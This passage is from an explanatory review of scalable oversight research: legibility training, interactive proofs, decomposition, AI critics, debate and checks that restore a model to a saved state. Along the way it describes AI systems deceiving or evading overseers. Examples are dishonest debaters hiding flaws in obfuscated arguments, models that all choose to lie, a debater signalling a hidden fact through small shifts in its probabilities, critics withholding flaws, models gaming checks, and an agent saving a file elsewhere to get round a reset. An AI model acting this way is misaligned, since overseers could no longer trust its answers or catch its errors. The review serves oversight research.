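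The legible model was about 60% accurate, compared with 80% for the model trained only to be correct, according to *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026). Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a *legibility tax*. Developers who compete on accuracy would have little reason to accept it.

Kim and Lee avoided the loss of accuracy by splitting the prover into two models. They trained one to solve problems, then left it unchanged and trained the other to rewrite its solutions so that the verifier could check them, without changing the answers. The solver alone was right 57.0% of the time, and the rewritten solutions were right 56.9% of the time. Their version of the ordinary game reached only 22.3%, although they note that its prover had no room to reason before writing its solution, which may explain part of the loss. They used small,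 old models and did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

A wide capability gap is a more serious obstacle. Kirchner and colleagues' method worked when the verifier was trained with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the computing power used to train the prover. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced a weak prover whose solutions were hard to check. The researchers suspected that a verifier can be too weak to check the work, though they could not rule out poor settings as the cause. A verifier as large as the prover did not work well either, perhaps because the prover could more easily predict the verifier's mistakes.

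Both experiments also relied on problems with known answers. For questions nobody can answer, developers would have to hope that a model keeps the habits it learned on easier ones. A human simulator, a model that tells people what they would believe, could keep writing clear but wrong solutions.

### When a conversation needs rules

In the headache example, a quotation could show the medical guidelines on disturbed vision, but not that the user's own symptoms are harmless. No proof checker can establish that either, and legibility training could at best make the reasoning easier to follow. All three methods help when the overseer can connect the claim to something they already trust, such as a document, a formal statement or a step they can work out themselves. Otherwise, the overseer still depends on the assistant's honesty.

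A user who asks for quotations or a formal proof when they think of it is still using free chat. The chat has a structured protocol if the assistant must meet a requirement whether or not the user asks, even if the rest of the conversation is free. For example, software might hide every verdict, or a company might refuse to run code without an accepted proof. Legibility training adds no rule to the conversation, because it changes the assistant beforehand.

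*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) shows how many rules an overseer needs for a mathematical guarantee. The overseer can ask for details and clarification, but only passed checks count as evidence. The overseer accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a threshold set in advance, and rejects it if a check fails or the rounds run out.

Suppose each check has a probability of at least e of exposing a false claim, whatever the assistant says. A false claim then passes k checks with probability at most (1 − e)ᵏ. A true claim can also fail, because the assistant may answer badly or the overseer may make a mistake. If each round avoids both problems with probability r, a true claim passes all k checks with probability rᵏ.

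Some claims suit this method well. Suppose an assistant claims that multiplying two large matrices, A and B, gives C. The overseer can choose a random column v of zeros and ones and compare A(Bv) with Cv, which takes far less arithmetic than multiplying A by B. If C is wrong, the results differ at least half the time, so a false claim has at most a 3% chance of passing five such checks. With r = 0.98, a true claim has a 90% chance of passing all five.

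Random checks are unreliable for other claims. If a conference schedule has to meet 200 requirements and breaks one, checking a requirement at random has only a 1 in 200 chance of finding the problem. Five checks would miss it 97.5% of the time. Reducing the chance of missing it to 5% would take about 600 independent random checks, three times as many as going through the whole list once.

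## Breaking the task into checkable parts

Although the conference schedule is hard to check at random, it is easy to check in full, because anyone can check each of its 200 separate requirements. *Decomposition* is meant to give other tasks the same form by replacing one judgement that the overseer can't make with several that they can. In *critique*, a model points to a specific flaw in an answer, and the overseer judges only whether that flaw is real.

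### From a question to its leaves

Suppose a 200-page report concludes that a tram line would cost a city less over 30 years than a new bus route, and a councillor wants to know whether the report supports this conclusion. The councillor can't judge the whole report at once, but can ask whether its estimates of construction and running costs are sound and whether it leaves out any major cost. The question about construction is still too big to check directly, so the councillor asks which finished tram lines the report used for comparison, how they differ from the planned one, and whether the arithmetic is right. Breaking these down further leads to questions small enough to check, such as whether the published accounts for one of those lines show a cost of €30 million per kilometre. The councillor can look that up in the accounts and confirm that 12 kilometres at that price come to €360 million.

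These bottom questions are the *leaves* of the tree. Some branches never reach a leaf that a person can check. One may end in a forecast, such as maintenance costs in 25 years, and another in a claim of absence, such as "no major cost is missing". Questions can also lead back to one another. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, give the example of solving climate change, which raises economic questions whose answers depend on climate predictions.

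Dividing the question still helps in such cases because it shows which uncheckable claims the conclusion depends on. If the tram stays cheaper even when maintenance costs twice the forecast, the councillor can accept the conclusion without knowing whether the forecast is right.

### Learning from combined answers

A tree like this can have thousands of questions, far more than one person can answer. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed *iterated amplification*, a way to train a model to help answer them. A person receives a question, asks copies of the model smaller questions, and combines the replies into an answer. Developers train the model to give that combined answer directly, then repeat the process with the improved model.

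At first the model answers at random, so the person can handle only questions they could have answered alone, such as what is in the accounts for one tram line. Once the model learns to answer these, the person can ask it about several lines at once and combine the answers into a verdict on the construction estimate. Once the model learns to give that verdict too, the person can combine it with others into a verdict on the whole report. To save the person's time, developers also train a second model to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers.

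Nobody has to read all 200 pages, because the person can split a question without seeing the whole document and look up small parts as needed. In later rounds, the person relies on a model that has already learned to answer the smallest questions and doesn't recheck its answers, so an error the model learned earlier can pass into any answer that depends on it.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five kinds of puzzle. One was to find where an item ends up after many repetitions of the same shuffle. Its position after 32 shuffles can be found by working out where it is after 16, then where an item starting from there would be after another 16. Halving the number repeatedly leads to a single shuffle, which can be looked up. The model learned all five puzzles almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers, with about twice the computation per question. It needed between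 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to divide a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

In these tests a hand-written program divided the questions, so they show that the training can work when a good division exists. They don't show whether people can divide a question about a tram line equally well. Christiano and colleagues expect that people can, partly because even an inefficient division is enough if it lets several copies of the model, coordinated by a person, do somewhat better than one copy alone.

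### Help with judging instead of answering

In the same year, Leike and colleagues proposed *recursive reward modelling*, which divides the work of evaluation. Developers first train a model on a task that people can judge unaided. That model then helps people judge a second model's work on a harder task, the second helps them judge a third, and so on.

To train a model to write reports like the councillor's, for example, people might use one helper to summarise the argument and another to compare figures with their sources. They can train these helpers because each has a narrower task than writing the report. Leike and colleagues use the example of a fantasy novel, which takes a long time to read and assess. Helpers could summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop, and most educated people could do these tasks too.

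The division has to cover everything that matters. If no helper looks for missing costs, a report that leaves some out scores as well as an honest one, and training doesn't discourage the omission. Leike and colleagues suggest having one model propose how to divide the evaluation and another point out what the proposal neglects, though the second model could miss the same thing as the first.

They also leave open whether mistakes accumulate. A slightly biased helper might teach the next model a larger bias, or people might be able to reduce such errors, perhaps by comparing several helpers. The answer matters more with each level, because the person leaves a larger share of the evaluation to the models.

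### When every part has to be right

If a conclusion depends on 100 steps that must all be right, and each is independently right 99% of the time, the whole is right with probability

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

For the overseer to be 90% sure that all 100 steps are right, each step must be right about 99.9% of the time. Splitting the work into smaller steps helps only if those steps are also more reliable. If each of the 100 steps becomes ten, the new steps must be right 99.9% of the time just to keep the chance that they are all right at 37%.

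Some conclusions tolerate errors better than others. If ten separate considerations all favour the tram, a mistake about one of them may not change the conclusion. But a single wrong step invalidates a proof, and one misplaced decimal point in the construction costs could reverse the report's conclusion. Christiano and colleagues saw a mild version of this problem in the shuffling puzzle, where the model was less accurate on questions that needed more levels of division.

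Redundancy can help a lot. Suppose three people answer each of the 100 questions, each is right 99% of the time, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on only about 0.03% of questions, and all 100 answers are right 97% of the time. Now suppose all three share half of their errors, perhaps because the source itself is misleading. The majority is then wrong on about 0.5% of questions, and the chance that all 100 answers are right drops to 60%. Three copies of one model are likely to share many of their errors.

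Spot checks are better at exposing careless work than at confirming that every step is right. Checking ten of the 100 steps at random will expose at least one error about 90% of the time if 20 steps are wrong, but only 10% of the time if one step is wrong. The overseer would do much better if someone could tell them which step to check.

### Finding a flaw and confirming one

Confirming a flaw is often easier than finding it, as in Leike's example of bugs in a large codebase. In the online discussion that began with the program that halts, Paul Christiano explained why this is true of software vulnerabilities. An attacker can put all their effort into hiding one weakness, while a defender has to check the whole program. That disadvantage mostly disappears once someone points to the weakness.

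Leike and colleagues express a related idea in logic. An answer x is good if it survives every possible objection y, which they write as

∃x ∀y φ(x, y),

meaning that there is an x such that φ(x, y) holds for all y. One model proposes x and another responds with y. If y is an objection, φ(x, y) means that x survives it, and the overseer has to judge only this one case. This settles whether x is good if the second model always finds an objection that defeats a bad answer, and if the overseer can recognise that it does.

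John Wentworth doubted that people can always recognise a flaw once someone points it out. He argued that jury trials are notoriously unreliable, which suggests that when one lawyer exposes a hole in the other's case, an ordinary juror may not be able to tell that the hole is real. Christiano had looked at entries in a contest for malicious code that appears innocent, and found that laypeople could recognise the attacks fairly quickly once someone explained them. He asked for examples of attacks that remained hard to recognise after an explanation.

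The two examples differ in what the overseer can test. A reviewer can check whether an attack on a program works by running it, but a juror can't go back and watch the crime. Juries also go wrong when evidence is missing or witnesses lie, so their record doesn't show how often jurors fail to follow a correct objection. Wentworth's point is strongest for claims like those in the headache case. If a critic objects that a visual disturbance can have a dangerous cause, and another source says this one doesn't, a layperson still has to decide between two medical claims.

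Critics can also object to sound answers. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are flawed, and a critic objects to 16 of those and to 24 of the 80 sound ones. An overseer who accepts every objection catches 16 flawed answers but rejects 24 sound ones. An overseer who accepts 90% of the valid objections and 10% of the false ones catches about 14 and rejects two or three. Only 4 of the 60 answers the critic passes are flawed, so a lack of objections is also evidence that an answer is sound, provided the critic isn't withholding any.

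### Critics in 2022 and 2024

Saunders and colleagues, then at OpenAI, trained language models to criticise summaries of short texts. Some people looked for flaws in the summaries unaided, while others saw eight criticisms from the best model and could adopt or edit them. People who saw the criticisms found about 50% more flaws, though most of the extra flaws were minor.

For a stricter test, the researchers had people write summaries with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Reviewers found that flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% of the time without it. The people who wrote the summaries judged 71% of the assisted reviewers' criticisms valid, and 73% of the unassisted reviewers'. The share of false alarms therefore hardly changed, but assisted reviewers made more criticisms, so the number of false alarms rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.4 per summary.

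Larger models wrote better criticisms, but their own summaries were harder to criticise. People found something to object to in more than 85% of summaries from the weakest models and in fewer than 70% from the best, partly because the better summaries had fewer flaws. But even among summaries in which people had found a flaw, models had more trouble writing a helpful criticism if a larger model had written the summary. As models got larger, their skill at criticising their own work grew faster than the difficulty of criticising it. The researchers saw no strong reason to assume this would continue, and the pattern was less clear on their artificial tasks. An overseer who keeps using an old critic on newer models should expect it to miss more flaws.

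Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues applied the idea to code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They paid programmers to hide subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each one, so the researchers knew what a critic should find. They then trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, using human ratings of its criticisms. It caught substantially more of the hidden bugs than programmers with a median of five years' Python experience, who spent about 50 minutes on each review. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred model-written reviews to human ones 63% of the time.

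The models also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints far more often than people did. Longer reviews caught more bugs but contained more false alarms. Programmers who started from CriticGPT's review and edited it caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, but invented fewer. The model searches for bugs and the person confirms them, as the asymmetry would suggest. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) describes the overall benefit more modestly, reporting that people with CriticGPT's help outperformed those without it 60% of the time.

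McAleese and colleagues also tested CriticGPT on training data that a person had rated "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a second person who reviewed the answer alongside the criticism substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Without a criticism, second reviewers gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. This comparison somewhat overstates how much the critic helped, because the first group included only answers it had flagged, and a persuasive false alarm would also lower a rating. Still, the first reviewers evidently missed many flaws.

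Most of the code in these tests was short, and the researchers did not study bugs spread across many lines. A critic can't point to such a bug in one place, so confirming it may take nearly as much work as finding it. OpenAI has since trained a code reviewer that can search a whole project and run the code, and reports that both abilities help it find more real problems and raise fewer false ones. Trębacz, in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, says that the company uses AI review on all its internal code changes and that 80% of developers' reactions are positive. She also warns that developers may rely on it too much and that models may learn to game the checks.

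### Small questions about a website

The website system built by Zhou and colleagues, with its tree of small questions, is a more recent test of decomposition. After each topic, such as visual design, the system summarises the user's preferences and revises the rest of the tree to fit them. At the end, a model turns all the preferences into a detailed specification. The table compares the tree's scores with the earlier scores for the other two methods.

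| | Initial request only | Free conversation | Tree of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The tree did best with all three models. It improved Gemini's score by 54% over free conversation, which is the gain Zhou and colleagues highlight, but free conversation had made Gemini's results worse than the initial request alone. Compared with the initial request, the tree improved Gemini's score by 19% and Claude's by less than 4%.

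DeepSeek-R1 played the user in these 37 cases. In a separate check, its answers matched the human consensus 68% of the time, while people agreed with one another 72% of the time. One hired human non-expert also worked through ten cases with GPT-5, and the specifications improved as this person answered more questions.

One of those cases shows how an overseer can defer even on small questions. The user was specifying a tool to monitor a website's speed around the world. The system asked three questions and told the user to reply "use recommended" if unsure, and the user did so for two of them. One of those two was about what should count as "slow", and its recommended option was to let the system decide. The finished specification left out two items on the checklist: a way for other programs to use the tool and a command-line version for technical staff.

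This test suits decomposition unusually well because the questions are mostly about what the user wants, and users can answer many of them without expert knowledge. They couldn't work out a drug's side effects by introspection, however finely the task was divided. The researchers warn that the system could also amplify an early misunderstanding, since each answer shapes the questions that follow.

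### What a division can hide

On factual questions, people often end up approving the model's answers one part at a time. In the study by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine parts on average and sent people the 20% on which it was least confident. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 10 points on questions that required web searches, but fell by 42 points on graduate-level science. These figures are rough because the test had only 122 questions from eight sources. People received just 0.5% of the parts on the long texts, so that gain probably came mostly from the model working in smaller steps.

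On the transcripts of suspicious behaviour, the model's questions were about gardening instead of deception, so each part could be right and the final answer still wrong. Shi and colleagues later tried to prevent this by having the model state the overall goal and explain how each part served it. With this change, the combined vote of three people was right 64.5% of the time, compared with 62.5% without help. But on questions that Gemini got wrong when working alone, their accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Their accuracy at recognising detailed plans that would be unsafe for an AI agent to carry out also fell, from 89.7% to 84.9%.

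These comparisons are observational, but the method itself offers a likely explanation. The model answered each part several times and left it for the person only if its answers disagreed too much. On a set of questions about different cultures, it filled in 96% of the parts itself and left nothing blank in 86.5% of sessions. If a model makes the same mistake every time, its answers agree, so the person is given the mistake as finished work.

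Other judgements may not divide into parts at all. Someone reading a transcript may sense that an assistant is manipulating the user although every message looks harmless on its own. Christiano and colleagues accept that solving the parts of a problem separately can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole. They point out that a model trained by amplification doesn't have to work in parts and may learn shortcuts that consider the whole problem at once. That could make the model more capable, but an overseer who asks it about the tram report would get a verdict without a tree of reasons to check.

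Critique has a similar limit, because a critic has to put the flaw into words. Saunders and colleagues made the comparison Leike described, between the flaws a model detects and those it mentions. They had a model write two summaries, then chose between them either by the model's own estimate of whether each had flaws or by how severe human judges found its written criticisms of each. Choosing by the model's estimate gave better summaries, though some of that advantage may have come from clues such as writing style, which help predict a low rating without revealing any particular flaw. Results on artificial tasks were mixed, with written criticisms doing better in addition and reading comprehension.

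A critic could also leave out a flaw that it is able to describe. Training on people's ratings does little to prevent this, because raters who don't know about a serious flaw can't mark the critic down for omitting it. Planting known bugs, as McAleese and colleagues did, solves this for flaws that people can think of and insert. Catching other omissions would require rewarding someone for exposing them, which debate tries to do.

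## How debate lowers the cost of judging

In *debate*, two models argue before a weaker judge in a zero-sum game, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes and omissions.

### Two models and a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a debate game for training models on questions that people can't judge directly. Two models see the question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements. A judge reads the exchange and decides which model said the most useful true things. Developers would train a model by having it play against copies of itself, as they do with programs for the board game Go. Once trained, the model can answer questions without a debate.

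Suppose someone asks two debating models, Alice and Bob, where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after the opening answers would choose Bali without thinking of the passport, and one who stopped after Alice's objection would choose Alaska without knowing about the express service. The debate should therefore continue until one side has nothing left that could change the judge's mind, even if the judge feels sure earlier.

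A complete case for either place would be a huge tree of arguments, replies and replies to replies, but the debate follows only one branch. If Bob had a better objection to Alice's last point, he would use it, so the lack of one is evidence that the branches nobody discussed would not have helped him more. This works only if both sides argue well and want to win.

Irving and colleagues expect it to be "harder to lie than to refute a lie", so they hope both models will learn to tell the truth. They call this expectation their central claim and say only experiments can show whether it is true in a particular setting.

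Debate addresses the third premise of the case against chat, that nothing in free conversation ensures checking becomes easier. Suppose the report on the tram line leaves out the cost of moving water pipes under the route. The councillor may never think to ask about pipes, but a debater arguing against the report can win by mentioning them. The other debater then has to show where the report counts this cost, and the councillor only has to look at that page.

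Debate also weakens the fourth premise, about training on approval, because a debater gains nothing from a convincing falsehood if the opponent can expose it. The first premise still applies, since the judge has to recognise the truth about whatever point the debate ends on. Irving and colleagues worry about *belief bias*, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether it fits what they already believe. Among other remedies, they suggest taking a majority vote of several judges, or finding out which questions people judge badly and not relying on debate for those.

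### From NP to PSPACE

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory to estimate how much a debate could add to a judge's abilities. They replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, H, and give the models unlimited computing power. The table shows which questions H can then settle.

| Procedure | The answer is yes if | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| H answers alone | H(q) accepts | P |
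| One model answers and H checks | some x makes H(q, x) accept | NP |
| One model answers, another objects once | some x makes H(q, x, y) accept for every y | a class above NP |
| The models alternate for polynomially many turns | some x₀, for every x₁, some x₂ and so on make H accept | PSPACE |

*PSPACE* is the set of problems a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the input's length, with no limit on time. It includes all of NP, and most computer scientists believe it is much larger. Judging a perfectly played debate corresponds to PSPACE, while checking a single unaided answer corresponds to NP.

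Counting primes shows how debate can reduce the judge's work. There are 82,025 primes below 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. Suppose one debater, Alice, says there are 82,026. Her opponent, Bob, asks for separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. The true counts are 43,390 and 38,635, so if Alice's two numbers add up to 82,026, at least one is wrong. Bob picks a wrong count, and Alice has to split that half in two and give a count for each part. After 20 rounds, the dispute is about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge has done 20 additions and one test, while a direct count would have taken about a million tests.

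To do this, Bob must know the right count for each half. That is easy below a million, but nobody could count the primes below 2¹⁰⁰⁰ the same way, though the theory assumes Bob could. Irving and colleagues describe these results as analogies and don't expect real models to solve everything in PSPACE. The analogy still suggests that a weak judge doesn't necessarily limit what people can learn from strong models.

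### Reading 23 bits out of a million

A debate could still be too long for anyone to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures *debate query complexity*, the number of bits a judge has to read to reach the right verdict.

A computation can be described as a circuit of gates, each of which turns two bits into one. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. Suppose Alice claims that a circuit's final output is 0 when it is really 1. The debate has three steps.

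1. Alice writes down the value of every gate.
2. Bob points to one gate.
3. The judge reads the gate's number, its value and its two inputs, and checks whether the value follows from the inputs.

The circuit's correct output is 1, so if Alice writes 0 as the final output, she must have filled in at least one gate incorrectly, such as by writing 0 for an AND gate whose inputs are both 1. Bob can win by pointing to that gate. If Alice fills in every gate correctly, the final output is 1, and Bob can win by pointing to that. If Bob points to anything else, Alice wins.

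In a circuit of s gates, a gate's number takes log₂(s) bits, and the judge reads three more for its value and inputs. The total is therefore at most

log₂(s) + 3.

With 2²⁰ gates, about a million, the judge reads 20 + 3 = 23 bits. Without Bob, the judge would have to check all million gates to be sure that Alice was right. Doubling the circuit adds only one bit, so with a billion gates, about 2³⁰, the judge reads 33 bits.

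Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that this is close to the best possible for many problems. If an answer depends on every one of n input bits, the judge has to read at least log₂(n) bits. More generally, the problems that efficient debates can decide are exactly those for which the number of bits grows in proportion to log n. (Strictly, the class is PSPACE/poly, which also lets the judge use a fixed set of notes for each input length.)

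The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. The circuit example needs much less, because Alice writes out the whole computation and Bob can check it gate by gate with about the same effort. Unlimited power matters when the full computation is too long for anyone to write down.

The judge must also be able to evaluate every step that Bob could point to. This is easy for an AND gate but not for a claim that a clinical trial was well run. A judge can sometimes evaluate a step without understanding the subject. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, which the debaters narrow down to one inference about "left adjoints" and "forgetful functors". Someone who knows neither term may still see that the conclusion follows from premises both sides accept.

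Finally, Bob has to find the error and report it. If Bob points to a correct gate, the judge rules for Alice, even if many other gates are wrong. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate requires two equally able models with proper incentives, one of which tells the truth. Two copies of a model that has learned a falsehood would not meet this condition, because neither would dispute the falsehood.

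Other theorists have tried to design debates that don't require unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes a game in which the debater arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even with limited computing time. But the debaters have to write out the argument in full, in steps a person could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the written argument can be far too long for a model to produce, even when the model's own reasoning is short. When it is too long, the debaters have to explore a small part of an argument that nobody has written out.

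### Flaws that neither side can find

Exploring only part of an argument creates a problem that researchers discovered in debates about physics questions with human debaters and judges. Barnes and Christiano reported on these debates in *Debate update* (2020). They had changed the rules to stop dishonest debaters from being evasive or shifting the meaning of their words, but dishonest debaters could still build long arguments with a fatal error that neither side could find. Barnes and Christiano call these *obfuscated arguments*.

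They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime without revealing its factors, which are extremely hard to find. A dishonest debater could claim that the number is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these statements is false but can't tell which. Splitting the ranges further doesn't help, because choosing the right half each time would amount to factoring the number.

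The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about a sound proof, saying that some step must be wrong without knowing which. Whether the proof is sound or flawed, the judge then sees a similar exchange, in which one side says the long argument probably contains a flaw, the other says it probably doesn't, and nearly every step anyone checks is right. Checking a few steps at random rarely settles the matter, because a single wrong step among 1,000 is easy to miss.

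A judge might see through the RSA example, since proving that the test works is much easier than finding the factors. But Barnes and Christiano thought that, for all the physics questions they were studying, debaters could construct obfuscated arguments with no obvious sign to distinguish them from honest ones. A dishonest debater repeatedly chooses a relevant statement that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong, then argues that it supports their answer. After many such steps, a false answer is likely to rest on some false statements, but the debater doesn't know which ones.

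This removes much of debate's theoretical advantage. Barnes and Christiano say that if the debaters have only polynomial computing time, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class *MA*, which is roughly NP with a checker that can also use random numbers. Debate could still help with arguments too long for a person to read, but only if the models have enough computing time to search them for a flaw, or if a wrong conclusion would require many flaws. Many expert judgements meet neither condition. A specialist may have good reason, from long experience, to be 90% sure of something but be unable to set out an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

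### Estimating what one cannot refute

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the opponent's task from refuting claims to estimating how likely they are to be true. Alice, the *prover*, divides a claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the *estimator*, gives a probability that each is true. Alice then chooses one of the smaller claims and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. The debate continues with that claim until it reaches one that a person can judge. Alice's reward is larger the further off Bob's estimates are, provided she has named the right direction.

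Suppose Alice divides a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither model can tell which. In an ordinary debate, Bob would have to pick the false part and would usually fail. As the estimator, Bob can instead give each part a 90% chance of being true and say that exactly one is false, so the argument as a whole is certain to fail. Alice can pick a true part and say that 90% is too low, but this estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If Alice hides the flaw again at the next level, Bob's estimate is off by about one point. Alice gains very little from these errors, so a flaw that neither side can locate no longer helps a dishonest prover.

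An honest prover, however, needs an argument that can withstand some doubt about its parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument *ρ-stable* if, for every ε, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing when each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong. Suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to change the result, so ρ is 4. If an argument has 100 steps that must all be right, ρ is 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step can make the conclusion certain to be wrong.

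They prove that an honest prover can win against any estimator if the prover's argument is stable and the prover can answer every smaller question itself. They also prove that for every prover, some estimator with comparable computing effort can prevent it from gaining by giving wrong answers, on average over many questions. The second result doesn't require stability, so the method errs on the side of safety. It may reject a correct argument that depends too delicately on its parts. A July 2026 revision fixed an error in the main theorem by correcting the definition of stability.

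How much effort counts as "comparable" depends heavily on how many parts each claim has. With q parts, the bound on the estimator's effort contains the factor 2^(3q), which is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten.

The guarantee for training also has strict conditions. It applies once the prover has settled on a strategy and the estimator has found a nearly best response to it. If ρ is 4 and the debate goes three levels deep, the theorem guarantees that the prover answers more than 95% of questions correctly only if stability fails on at most about one question in 25,600 and the prover's ability to answer the smaller questions fails no more often than that. Training might work under looser conditions, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

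### Whether honest play is enough to win

In the prover–estimator game, the estimator's winning strategy can depend in complicated ways on the prover it faces. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, autumn 2026) introduces a game for the same stable arguments that removes this dependence. Alice divides a claim into parts and says which are true. Bob can win at once by showing that the argument is too sensitive to errors in its parts. Otherwise, he picks a part at random, with probabilities calculated from the argument's structure, and the debate continues with that part.

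Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 support it, so Alice must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a one in four chance of finding an error, even if he knows nothing about the papers. If Alice had said that only 50 papers support the claim, a single error could overturn her argument, and Bob could object that it is too sensitive to errors.

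Li and colleagues prove that an honest Alice always wins if the argument is stable and she can answer every part. If her original answer is wrong, Bob has at least a 1/ρᵈ chance of exposing it by following the rules, whatever Alice does, where d is the number of levels. Honest play is therefore the best strategy for both sides on every question, not just on average.

With ρ = 4 and three levels, one debate catches a wrong answer with a probability of at least 1 in 64, and 300 debates, each ending with one human judgement, catch it about 99% of the time. If every claim had 99 parts, judging all the smallest claims would take 99³, or about 970,000, judgements. Li and colleagues also prove that no method that learns about human judgement only by asking people questions can use substantially fewer than ρᵈ judgements for such arguments.

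In *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, Sornwanee (2026) asks what several AIs would choose to say if they all knew the truth. In this small mathematical model, the AIs speak in turn to a person who must choose between two answers. Each AI's main goal is for the person to choose its answer, and it shares the credit with any others that gave the same one. If the AIs all agree, there is no debate and the person has to accept their answer. Otherwise, they present evidence, and the person believes the side with more of it without allowing for how the AIs selected it.

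If the truth is slightly easier to support than the lie and the models slightly prefer the person to be wrong, two models will both tell the truth, because a liar would lose to an honest opponent. With three models, one side always has a majority and supplies more evidence, which outweighs the truth's small advantage, so all three lie. If instead the lie is slightly easier to support and the models slightly prefer the person to be right, two models will both lie and three will all tell the truth.

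Sornwanee proves this for any number of models, but only when these preferences and the difference in evidence are small. With the usual two debaters, the outcome then depends on which answer is easier to support, much as in Irving's central claim.

Even a debate that ends with the right verdict may influence the judge in other ways. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debater who must show that a bridge is unsafe. The debater can argue this truthfully but choose evidence that also suggests the owner neglected maintenance, which nobody asked about.

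In one version of debate, Alice reports a probability at every step and the judge tolerates small errors. Alice can shift every report slightly up or down to signal a hidden fact. If the shifts are small enough, her chance of winning against an honest opponent provably stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the chance that the computation under debate outputs yes. The information revealed about the hidden fact can still grow in proportion to the number of steps, until the debate has revealed a substantial part of it. The proof assumes that the steps are uncertain, because a probability near 0 or 1 leaves little room for a shift.

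As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the opponent challenge the average error over many steps. Averaging over four times as many steps makes a shift half as large detectable, but the judge has to do more work. The guarantee covers only this way of signalling, so a debater might still convey other things through its choice of true statements.

### Questioning one model from a saved state

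Chen and colleagues try to avoid the need for an opponent by using a single model and random checks. They consider tasks in which an algorithm combines many human judgements, such as whether each passage of a long contract is acceptable. No method of this kind can work for every such task, because if the result depends on every judgement being right, the checker has to check them all. The method therefore requires the task to be *robust*, meaning that the result stays the same if a small share of the judgements are wrong. Asking several people each question and taking the majority answer can make a task more robust.

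*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) makes this much less work by saving a model's state and restoring it later. The model works out the whole task, including its claims about how people would answer every question. The checker asks about one part of this work, restores the model to its state before that question, and asks about another part. After the reset, the model has no record of the first question, so it can't adapt its second reply to it. Its replies are therefore as fixed as if it had written everything down in advance. Barnes and Christiano had similarly let debaters question an earlier saved copy of their opponent to catch the opponent contradicting itself.

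Suppose the result would stay the same even if 5% of the human judgements were wrong. To reach a false result, the model must then misreport more than 5% of them. The checker picks 36 judgements at random and asks people to make them. The chance that none of the 36 was misreported is at most 0.95³⁶, or about 16%. Guan and colleagues prove that, after allowing for other ways to cheat, a dishonest model succeeds at most a third of the time, even with unlimited computing power. Ten independent repetitions reduce this chance to less than one in 50,000. An honest model with the right result always passes. The number of judgements people must make depends on how robust the task is to wrong judgements, not on how many judgements the whole task involves.

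In an experiment, an image classifier took the place of human judges. The method needed about 76 of the classifier's judgements to check a computation that used up to 67 million.

Like stability in debate, robustness here ensures that a false conclusion requires many errors, so random checks can find an error without an opponent who knows where to look. Guan and colleagues' method also requires someone to specify the whole computation in advance, and the checker has to process that specification once before using it. In Li and colleagues' method, Alice divides up the question during the debate, which suits questions that nobody has yet turned into a fixed procedure.

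Rewinding also fails if the model can store information somewhere that the reset doesn't reach. For example, an AI agent that can save a file on another computer could record each question there, read the file after being restored, and adapt its next answer to the checker's earlier questions.

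## Debate compared with a single adviser in experiments

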